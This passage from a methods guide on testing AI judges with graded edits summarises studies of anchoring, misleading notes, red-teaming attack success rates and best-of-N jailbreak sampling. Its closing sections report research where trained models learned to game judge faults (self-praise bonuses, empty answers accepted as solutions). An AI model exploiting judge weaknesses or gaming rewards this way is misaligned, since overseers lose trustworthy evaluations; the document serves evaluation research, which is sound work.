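| 10% extra risk | 0.7 errors | 0.8 errors |
| Threshold (F = 0.5) | 2.0 errors | 2.0 errors |
| 50% of summaries flagged | 2.0 errors | 2.7 errors |
| 75% of summaries flagged | 3.7 errors | Never |

The 10% level is of little use here because no summary can contain 0.7 of an error, and a judge that catches one faulty summary in ten is rarely good enough. The higher levels are more useful and also show how the judges differ. If an application needs a judge to catch three-quarters of summaries with four errors, Judge D is just about adequate and Judge E is not.

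Toxicologists normally base safety limits on the lower end of the confidence interval, because the true harmful dose may be lower than the estimate. The lower end is also the cautious choice when testing whether a judge ignores headings, since the judge may start to react to fewer headings than estimated. The upper end is the cautious choice when testing error detection. Judge D's 75% point is 3.7 errors, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.4, so a tester can be fairly confident that the judge catches three-quarters of summaries with five errors, but not of those with four.

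Benchmark doses still depend on the choice of curve. More and colleagues deal with this by fitting a standard set of formulas and averaging the results, giving more weight to those that the data support better. Even so, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, objected that EFSA's new and old software gave different benchmark doses, according to minutes published by EFSA (2024). Testers who compare judges should use the same formula and software for all of them and report which they used.

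### Scores on a scale

A judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5 needs a different benchmark response, since a score can fall without crossing any pass mark. The EPA prefers to use the smallest change that matters in practice. For a judge, that could be the minimum penalty δ in the expected relation. If nobody can say what size of change matters, the EPA suggests using a change equal to one standard deviation of the untreated group.

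Suppose the scores of clean summaries have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Judge A, from the first example, takes off 0.5 points for one error and 1.1 for two, so a straight line between those doses reaches 0.6 at about 1.2 errors. Judge B takes off 0.1 points for two errors and 1.3 for four, so its line reaches 0.6 at about 2.8 errors.

Averages treat the step from 5 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 1. To avoid that assumption, the tester can treat the scores as ordered categories. One common model has the same form as the graded response model, with the dose in place of the text's quality:

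ln(Pr(*Y* ≤ *k*) / Pr(*Y* > *k*)) = *c*ₖ + *b* × *h*(*x*)

Here *Y* is the score and *h*(*x*) is the dose or a function of it. Each boundary between scores has its own constant *c*ₖ, but all share the slope *b*. The constants would differ widely for a judge whose score drops from 5 to 4 after one error and from 4 to 3 only after six.

A simpler option is to convert the scores to pass or fail, but More and colleagues advise against this because it can discard information. Their guidance covers model averaging only for continuous and yes-or-no data, so testers with ordered scores need other software.

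### Trends and curves without a fixed shape

The EPA advises fitting a curve only when the data show a trend with dose or an effect large enough to matter in practice. A *trend test* can detect a trend even when no single dose differs significantly from the zero dose. Suppose a weak judge flags 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 summaries out of 20 at the five doses. The largest difference, six against one, has a p-value of 0.09. But the Cochran–Armitage test, which checks whether the proportion rises steadily across the doses, gives 0.014 if the doses are treated as equally spaced and 0.019 if the test uses the actual numbers of errors.

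That version assumes different summaries at each dose. When every summary appears at all five doses, *Page's test* makes better use of the data by ranking the scores within each summary and checking whether the ranks follow the doses. Both tests show only that the response tends to move in one direction, not whether it moves enough. A single slope can also hide an uneven rise.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues treated the four kinds of work record as equal steps and found that each step multiplied the odds of rejecting correct work by 1.44. At that rate, the short record, the detailed record and the record with a claimed second check would multiply the odds by 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0 relative to no record. When the researchers estimated each level separately, the figures were 1.40, 2.82 and 2.71. The odds about doubled between the short and detailed records, and the claimed second check added nothing.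 If the detailed record was enough to trigger the effect, removing only the claimed check from a longer record would not reduce it.

A tester who has no reason to expect an S-shape can use *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the detection rate never falls as the dose rises. The fit leaves rates unchanged if they already rise with the dose, and replaces neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order with their average. For example, if a judge flags 60 of 200 summaries with one error and 52 of 200 with two, the fitted rate is 28% at both doses.

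Judge D's rates are already in order. Drawing straight lines between them puts the 75% point at 3.9 errors, compared with 3.7 on the smooth curve. The gap is small, so the answer hardly depends on the S-shape. An isotonic fit is usually less precise than a well-chosen curve, and it can average away a real reversal, so the tester should plot the raw rates as well.

The curve may not be S-shaped. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives an S-shape for decision-makers who find nearby levels hard to tell apart, but models may not work like that. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the share of "yes" answers jumped between evidence scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. The models responded to whether a tool would help or harm but not to how much, and a simple step predicted their answers as well as the logistic curve did. The slope of a smooth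 curve fitted to such data would wrongly suggest a gradual response.

### Beyond the tested doses

A fitted curve predicts a flagging rate for any dose, including untested ones. Suppose a tester fits Judge E's results with the lapse rate fixed at zero. The best curve predicts about 45, 75, 113 and 149 flagged summaries at one, two, four and eight errors, compared with the actual 38, 80, 122 and 142. The fit looks tolerable on a graph, but the curve reaches 75% at about 8.2 errors, just beyond the highest tested dose, and continues towards 100%. The tester would conclude that Judge E reliably flags very bad summaries, when it misses a quarter of them.

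Dong and colleagues also extrapolated some of their cutoffs, the evidence scores at which the fitted curve crosses 50% "yes" answers. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50% at any score tested. Their formula has no lapse rate, so a model that says "yes" to only 45% of clearly helpful actions appears to need more evidence, even though stronger evidence might not make it say "yes" more often. The researchers rely only on the sign and rank order of the cutoffs, and they report any cutoff beyond the range of the scores as a bound.

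If the observed rate never reaches 75%, a tester can report the 75% point as "above 8 errors, if it exists." Before reporting a point inside the tested range, the tester should refit the curve without the highest dose. If the point moves a long way, the estimate depends on that single dose, and testing more summaries at nearby doses would make it more reliable.

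## Reading the shape of the response

The shape of a curve suggests how a judge responds to a fault, but different causes can produce the same shape. A flat curve, for example, may mean that the judge ignores the fault or that the edits changed nothing it could detect. A tester has to rule out the other explanations before using the curve to choose or repair a judge.

### Five shapes

A curve that falls steadily, by about the same amount at each dose, suggests that the judge takes into account how much of the fault a text contains. But the average can fall steadily even when no single text's score does. For example, a judge might give every summary either 5 or 1, with a quarter of the summaries dropping from 5 to 1 at the first error, another quarter at the second, and so on up to the fourth. The average would then fall by exactly one point per error, although each summary loses four points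 at once.

If the curve is step-like, the judge seems to respond to whether a feature is present rather than how much of it there is. A coarse scale can also produce steps, because a judge with three possible scores can show a gradual loss of quality only as one or two jumps. Uneven doses can also produce them, as in the ladder about American independence, where only the last version had the wrong answer.

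A flat curve has more possible explanations than any other shape. The scores may already be at the bottom of the scale and unable to fall (a floor effect), or at the top and unable to rise (a ceiling effect). The scale may be too coarse to show a small change, or the test may have too few items to detect one. The edit may also have failed to make the intended change, as happened with many of the edits meant to turn one observation into a general fact.

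A saturating curve moves and then levels off. Judge E's curve levels off because of its 25% lapse rate. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge's curve also has to level off once the score reaches 1, even if the judge detects every further error.

Finally, a curve can reverse direction. This may happen because the judge treats very damaged text differently, but small reversals are often due to chance. If the true score falls by 0.1 at each dose and each average has an independent standard error of 0.1, two neighbouring averages will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

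### Adding noise until performance should fall

*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) proposes using a judge's response to noise to decide whether to trust it, on the reasoning that a model that uses its input should do worse as the input gets noisier. The paper's "judge" labelled data instead of assessing other models' answers, so the response is a change in its accuracy.

The model was GPT-5 mini, and each prompt contained 20 labelled examples. Most tasks came from the UCI repository, a public collection of data tables. In classification tasks, the model chose a category, such as the species of a flower from its measurements. In regression tasks, it predicted a number, such as a car's fuel consumption. In four further tasks, it identified the sentiment of a text.

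For the tables, the researchers added random noise to the numeric columns and set its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio. At 40 decibels, the noise's standard deviation is 1% of the column's, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. One kind of noise was independent across columns, and another had the same correlations as the columns. For the texts, severity ran from 0 to 1 and set the chance of corrupting each word, for example by dropping it or adding a typo.

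They ran every level of noise five times and fitted a straight line:

*P* = β₀ + β₁*n* + error

Here *P* is performance and *n* is severity, which for tables is 40 minus the signal-to-noise ratio. Khomiakov and Frellsen called a task sensitive if the slope β₁ was significantly below zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Performance fell significantly on 49 of 138 classification tasks, 5 of 21 regression tasks and all four text tasks. They suggest that on the other tasks the model may rely on memorised data or weak cues, and they would accept a judge only for tasks where performance falls.

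Accuracy can have a significant negative slope without declining steadily. Suppose accuracy at five equally spaced levels is 80%, 70%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and repetitions at the same level typically differ from their average by two points. The slope test gives a p-value of about 0.004, even though accuracy rises over the last two steps. The researchers acknowledge that their test only approximately checks whether performance never improves with more noise, and that it can miss nonlinear declines.

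Such declines are likely here because decibels are logarithmic. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 40 to 30 decibels raises the noise from 1% to 3% of the column's standard deviation, while lowering it from 10 to 0 raises the noise from 32% to 100%. Even a model that responds sensibly may show almost no change until the last few noise levels.

A non-significant slope does not prove that the model is insensitive. On a task about the energy efficiency of buildings, the fitted lines for R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, fall by about 0.1 over 40 decibels. The p-values were 0.055 and 0.059 for the two kinds of noise, so the task counted as insensitive. A task about the productivity of garment workers counted as sensitive, although its fitted accuracy fell by less than one percentage point over the same range. The labels therefore depend on how precisely the test measured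 the slope as well as on how far performance fell.

The counts are also approximate. The paper counts a task as sensitive if either kind of noise gave a significant result, and it mentions no correction for multiple tests. If noise had no effect on any task and the two tests were independent, about 13 of the 138 classification tasks would still be counted as sensitive. Some labels also contradict the p-values printed beside them. By those p-values, six regression tasks would be sensitive instead of five. The superconductivity task would not be one of them, although the paper counts it as sensitive with p-values of about 0.20.

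A low starting point may explain many of the flat results. Median accuracy on clean data was 69% for sensitive classification tasks and 62% for insensitive ones, and the interval for the difference ran from −4 to 19 points. Khomiakov and Frellsen take this as a hint that insensitivity is associated with poor judgment. But a model that scores 55% on a balanced two-way choice can fall only five points before it reaches chance, so poor performance can also cause the flat line. When the task was to tell from brain recordings whether someone's eyes were open, the slope was zero for both kinds of noise. A model that gave every row the same label would produce that result, much as Judge C would.

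On other tasks, the noise may have removed little that the model needed. The prompt showed at most ten columns, and only 1 of 17 tasks with more than 50 columns in the table was sensitive, compared with 23 of 48 tasks with ten or fewer. A tester could check this by giving the same noisy data to a simple statistical model. If that model's accuracy also stays the same, the flat line reflects the noise more than the judge.

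The text results are clearer, but the test is easy to pass, since any model that reads the words must do worse once enough of them are gone. From no corruption to the maximum, fitted accuracy fell by 21 points on IMDB film reviews and by 37 to 42 points on the other three sets. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell least on IMDB because guessing between two labels is already right half the time, but SST-2 also has two labels and had the largest drop. SST-2 texts are single sentences, so corruption probably leaves fewer clues in them than in a long review.

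### A prior score that should not matter

An earlier judge's score can remain in the prompt when software sends a revised answer back for assessment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this affects the new score. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

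The researchers used 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- The prompt contained no note about earlier work.
- A note described the answer as a revision.
- A note described it as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, chosen at random between 0 and 3.99.

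With four sampling temperatures and 100 calls per combination, there were 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a valid score. The answers never changed, so the average score should have been the same in all three conditions, but the full note lowered it by 0.01 to 0.71 points, depending on the judge. The 95% interval lay below zero for seven of the eight judges, though for Llama 3.3 70B the drop was only 0.025 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, and the share of answers it scored at or above the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. The intervals come from resampling the 20 tasks rather than the individual calls.

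GPT-4.1 scored one creative-writing answer with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, to test whether the value of the prior score mattered. The average score was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. The probability that the score began with a 4 rose from 0.07 without a note to 1.00 with the full note, and hardly varied with the prior score. This looks like a step, but the first digit is too coarse to show that the value had no effect, because the judge could give decimals and 4.1 and 4.9 both begin with a 4.

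In a test with a summary about relativity, the value clearly mattered. The slope in this table is the rise in the judge's score for each extra point of prior score:

| Prompt | No note | Full note | Shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning to ignore the note | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the basic prompt, the fitted score rises from about 3.4 to 4.2 as the prior score rises from 1.0 to 3.9. The warning removes this slope, but scores remain lower than with a prompt that has no note. A tester who compared only different prior scores would miss this drop and conclude that the warning had worked. A test that varies the prior score therefore needs a no-note condition as well as a low prior score.

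A flat slope is evidence of a step only if the note also shifts the score. In similar tests of one answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had flat slopes and almost no shift, so they did not respond to the note. A ceiling could also distort the results, because an answer that already gets 5.00 can only lose points. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at 60 combinations of judge and task with average scores between 3.0 and 4.5 without a note. The full note lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, so a ceiling cannot fully explain the drop.

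### Why the number needs a matched control

The full note adds a prior score and an attempt number to the revision note, and changes the layout. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so every full note also implied that an earlier judge had rejected the answer. A judge that responded only to the rejection would produce a step, with its scores shifting by the same amount whatever prior score it saw.

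A matched control would keep the same note but replace the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as "Section number: 2.7". If the judge's score fell as far, the cause would be the rest of the note or the presence of any number; if the drop disappeared, it would be the claim about an earlier assessment. A version with "Prior score: not recorded" would then test whether mentioning that assessment lowers the score even without a value. Prior scores above 4 would also help, because a prior score of 5 should raise the judge's score if the cause is anchoring, but lower it if the cause is a general penalty for revised work. The researchers left out such scores because answers that scored that high would have been accepted, not returned for revision.

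GPT-4.1 was also tested on messages from a compliance system, each with a human label. Among 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without a note and 11.3% with a note containing the wrong label. On 219 other messages, a note with a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Here a warning brought the estimated loss to zero, with an interval from a 5-point loss to a 4.6-point gain. Whether a warning works therefore has to be tested on each task.

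### Varying what a misleading note claims

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check another model's work. Before starting, the judge received a false note stating that a domain expert had already found the work complete or incomplete, whichever contradicted the judge's usual verdict. Averaged over four judges and five datasets, the note reversed 31% of verdicts that had been correct. A weak version, in which the writer admitted to only skimming the work, reversed 11%.

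They then varied the note one property at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed work and marked which of seven or nine types of error each contained. The response was the share of previously unmarked types that it marked after reading the note. If it had first marked two of seven types and then marked two more after reading the note, the response would be two out of five, or 40%.

When the note said that an automated checker had tagged the work as "possibly" containing the errors, the response was 21.9%. It rose to 35.3% for "appearing to", 40.9% for "likely" and 62.4% for "definitely". The same sentence without a qualifier gave 53.5%, between "likely" and "definitely". The order is convincing, but the words have no numeric scale, so we can't tell from the uneven gaps whether the effect speeds up. The response to "possibly" may also not reflect belief in the claim, since notes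 that only asked the judge to check for the errors produced about the same response, 22% to 24%.

Repeating a strong note did not produce a steady rise. The researchers added the note to the record of the work that the judge was checking, and the response was 43.2% when it appeared once, 33.9% when it appeared five times and 42.0% when it appeared 25 times. The drop at five may not be an effect of repetition, because the single note was at the end of the record and the repeated notes were scattered through it. Position has a large effect, since the same note gave 77.2% in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. To isolate repetition, a tester would have to keep the last note in the same place each time.

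Brown and colleagues also plotted the share of reversed verdicts against the number of turns the judge took. The share rose with more turns for the two Claude judges and fell for two open models. The judges chose how long to investigate, so these are not dose-response curves. Harder cases may take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

### Unfavourable cues and favourable ones

On four of the five datasets, notes that claimed failure reversed more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. On web research tasks, the reversal rates were 53% for failure and 14% for success. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where the rates were 21% for failure and 36% for success.

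Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found a similar asymmetry in scores from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added favourable or unfavourable cues of seven types, such as a claimed author or earlier reviewers' opinions. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable ones raised them by 0.02 to 0.24. The favourable average leaves out two types of cue that lowered scores, and including them would reduce it.

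A ceiling effect could plausibly have explained the asymmetry, because clean answers averaged about 8.5. A stricter prompt lowered that average to about 5.5, but the asymmetry remained. People also compared answers with and without the cues for six of the seven cue types. Their quality ratings stayed within a margin set in advance, so a real difference in quality is an unlikely explanation.

Unequal doses are harder to rule out. One favourable edit inserted a single citation, while its unfavourable counterpart marked several claims "citation needed" and added a statement that no source supported them. The unfavourable edit may be stronger. To compare the two directions fairly, a tester would need edits of several strengths in each direction, with the strengths matched by people who had not seen the judge's scores.

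Another possible explanation is that any note about earlier reviewers lowers the score, whatever it says. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points, and a note that most liked it lowered the score by about 0.46. A judge equally sensitive to praise and criticism would produce both results if the note itself lowered the score by 1.01 points and its message added or subtracted 0.55. A neutral note, such as "Reviewers have read this answer", would test this. The explanation does not fit every cue, since a claim of careful revision raised the score by 0.78 points and a claim that nobody had reviewed the answer lowered it by 0.57.

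### Scores that crowd towards the middle

Some judges rarely use the ends of a scale, which can flatten both ends of a curve. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), models scored clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings included about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image model trained for the task. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5.

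Some crowding toward the middle is unavoidable, because a wrong score for a 0 must be too high and a wrong score for a 5 must be too low. But the same limits applied to the trained image model, and 26% of its scores were wrong toward the middle, compared with 34% for GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues used new prompts to test two possible explanations, that GPT-5 lacked examples and that medical terms made it cautious. Adding five example drawings for each score raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst ones only from 35% to 41%. A lack of examples was therefore part of the problem. Removing the medical terms cut accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

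The researchers argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but avoids extreme scores. Their figures support this at the bottom of the scale, where 35% of drawings that deserved a 0 received a 0, compared with only 2% of those that deserved a 1. At the top, 22% of drawings that deserved a 5 received a 5, as did 26% of those that deserved a 4. If GPT-5 were only reluctant to give 5s, it should still have given them more often to the best drawings. It seems not to have distinguished the two groups, at least without examples.

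On a dose ladder, a judge that gives clean texts a 4 may give the same score after the first error is added. Asking it to compare the two versions directly would show whether it can detect the difference.

### Choosing the next test

| Shape | Possible meaning | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | The judge weighs the amount of the fault | Sudden drops at different doses average out; damage from rewriting builds up | Plot each text separately; run a matched sham ladder |
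| Step-like | The judge reacts to presence, not amount | Coarse scale; uneven doses; another change made at the same time | Add scale points and doses near the jump; use a matched control with irrelevant content |
| Flat | The judge ignores the feature | Floor or ceiling; coarse scale; too few items; ineffective edit | Start with mid-scale texts; compare the interval with the tolerance; have people check the edit |
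| Saturating | The judge misses some faults at any dose | Scores reach the end of the scale or crowd towards the middle; later errors add little harm | Have the judge compare the two highest doses directly; inspect the faults it still misses |
| Reversing | The judge treats large doses differently | Chance; dropped unreadable verdicts; position changes with dose; any added note lowers the score | Repeat with new items; count unreadable verdicts; fix the position; add a neutral note |

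## How graded tests compare with ad hoc red-teaming

A graded test starts from a list of features, while red-teamers try whatever might produce a wrong verdict and adjust each attempt based on the last. Suppose a red team reports 12 unfaithful summaries that Judge D, the imaginary pass-or-fail judge, failed to flag. Nobody can turn this count into a failure rate, because the team may have tried 20 summaries or 2,000, and it picked ones that seemed likely to get through. By contrast, Judge D's 77% miss rate at one error on the ladder applies to a defined group of texts, and another tester can check it.

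| | Graded test | Ad hoc red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The change in the verdict at each dose of a named feature | Whether this team can find a failure with this much effort |
| Inputs | A sample of texts with planned edits | Whatever the testers think of |
| Repeating it | Possible with the same texts and edits | Depends on the team, its instructions and its number of attempts |
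| A clean result | The failure rate on similar texts is probably below some bound | This team found nothing |

### Repeating the test

Two red teams can examine the same judge and find different faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Automating the work doesn't remove this variation. In simulations for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), changing the instructions changed both the number and the kinds of attacks and harms produced.

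Graded tests are easier to repeat than ad hoc red-teaming, but another team can reproduce a curve only if the first team publishes the edited texts as well as the instructions. Given the same instruction, one model can produce harder edits than another, as happened in the MAWILE experiments.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of targets on which an attack succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one,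 a comparison that would be unfair at any sample size.

The number of attempts causes the same problem. Suppose each attempt to get a bad answer past a judge has a 2% chance of success. A team that makes one attempt per answer will report a success rate of about 2%. A team that makes 50 independent attempts per answer, and counts a success if any of them works, will report

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 64%

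although the judge is the same.

Published comparisons have compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. In one earlier comparison, a method with a success rate of 89% seemed far better than a rival with 31%. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival generated only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response complied. This was close to the 88% reported for the best specialised method in another study, although the two studies used different judges.

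The calculation from 2% to 64% assumes that every answer is equally vulnerable. If one answer in five has a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt and the others have none, the rate for one attempt is still 2%, but the rate for 50 attempts is only 20%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that vary between items. For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is then roughly

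1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on how vulnerability varies. A small α means that extra attempts add little. From 100 attempts per request, the model predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of two attacks can also reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A red team should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes for each item as well as the overall rate.

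### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The person or model that decides whether each attempt worked, here called the evaluator, also affects the success rate. Let *a* be the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the evaluator counts, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it counts by mistake. On average, the reported rate is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%. The evaluator is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* and *f* are 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. The evaluator's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

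In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight evaluators from those papers on the same responses, including 520 from each of two Llama models for one attack. For that attack, a human annotator counted successes in 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Changing the cutoff on one evaluator's five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered its combined rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

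Two evaluators gave opposite results about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed many successful requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference found with OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

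One person provided the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The disagreement between evaluators doesn't depend on those labels. It makes small differences between models unreliable, but large differences can still be informative. All eight evaluators found a second attack far more successful than the first, by between 58 and 91 points.

A graded test avoids part of this problem. If the tester replaces a correct date with a wrong one, the tester knows before the judge reads the text that the score should drop. A red team usually has to establish afterwards that an answer was bad and that the judge was wrong to pass it.

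### What a clean result proves

When a graded test finds no failures, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate for similar texts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. To draw conclusions about real use, Kaur requires that the test be large enough, that its inputs represent real use, and that good performance carry over to new variants of those inputs.

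The calculation compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate *p* and a lower rate *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

Λ₀ = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))ⁿ

If there is exactly one failure, the multiplier is

Λ₁ = (1/*r*) × ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))ⁿ⁻¹

A multiplier of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. With 520 trials and *r* = 0.5, the results are:

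| Rates compared | No failure | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur concludes that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the higher rate is 1%, both results favour the lower rate. On average, 520 trials would produce about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. When failures are rarer, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

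A test that finds no failures needs about −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)) trials to reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of their earlier value. A tenfold reduction takes 458 trials when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur derives τ from the stakes as 1/(*LO*), where *O* is the prior odds of the higher rate and *L* is how many times worse it is to accept a bad system than to delay a good one. With even odds and *L* = 100, τ is 0.01, and the test needs 915 trials at 1%.

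The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, except that a trial is a whole campaign. A hundred attempts, each based on the last, count as one trial. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in a bad judge and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable judge. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the judge is bad by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustration, rates of 90% and 10% make this one-ninth, so a single campaign that finds nothing is strong evidence that the judge is acceptable. With rates of 90% and 85%, five such campaigns together are weaker evidence than that one, because the red team finds failures in acceptable judges almost as often as in bad ones.

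Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report *q*₁, so few red teams could do this calculation. A developer can estimate *q*₁ for a judge fairly easily by planting a fault, such as a hidden bonus for some feature, and counting how many independent teams find it. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because it requires a judge already known to be acceptable.

### Bounding the failures nobody has seen

A red-teaming campaign could also support a claim about unknown faults if its inputs came from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The tester samples sessions at random and records whether each contains a kind of failure not seen before. The bound tends to fall as new kinds become rare. It remains valid however often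 the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough.

In simulations based on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. Letting a cheap, imperfect evaluator label most of the failures reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943. Testers can sample some tasks more often than others if they know by how much. Testers who follow their hunches don't know this, so they can't use the method to state a failure rate.

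### Where red-teaming is stronger

A graded test can't measure a feature that nobody has thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for such features:

1. A model rewrites wrong answers to include a feature that judges are known to favour.
2. The judge compares them with correct answers and explains its choices.
3. The model reads the explanations of the judge's mistakes and suggests other features that may have misled it.
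4. The model adds each suggested feature to the wrong answers in a separate test set. A feature counts as a bias if the judge's error rate rises.

The search reported between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models, including a preference for novelty and a preference for answers that match the source word for word. The features raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. But any rise in the error rate counted as a bias, so a feature with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. The list is a good source of features to test, but the reported counts are probably too high.

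Red-teaming can also disprove a universal claim with a single example. Suppose a developer claims that headings never affect a judge's score, and a tester finds one summary that repeatedly gets a 4 without headings and a 3 with them. The tester doesn't need a representative sample to show that the claim is false, but does have to repeat the runs to rule out noise and check that adding the headings changed nothing else in the summary. One such example wouldn't disprove a weaker claim, such as that headings change at most 3% of verdicts.

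### Worst cases when a model trains against the judge

A judge that rarely fails on ordinary answers can fail often in training, because the model is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted faults by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, its score on a medical benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar problem without planted faults. Its models learned to satisfy the judge used in training, but a stronger judge did not rate their answers as better.

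A model may exploit a different fault from the one to which the judge is most vulnerable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often seven judges accepted 14 kinds of answer that contained no solution. They multiplied each acceptance rate by the share of the model's responses of that kind, and called the product *exposure*. With 256 responses per training step, a kind that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one.

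The model exploited a fault in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Someone who audited only the judge would therefore have picked the wrong fault in the other six runs. The judge's worst fault still mattered, because in some runs a kind of answer with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one.

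Before training, Lyu and colleagues taught the model to produce these empty answers, because it almost never did so naturally. Without this preparation, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which fault a model will exploit first than about how often models exploit faults in ordinary training.

### Where graded tests go wrong

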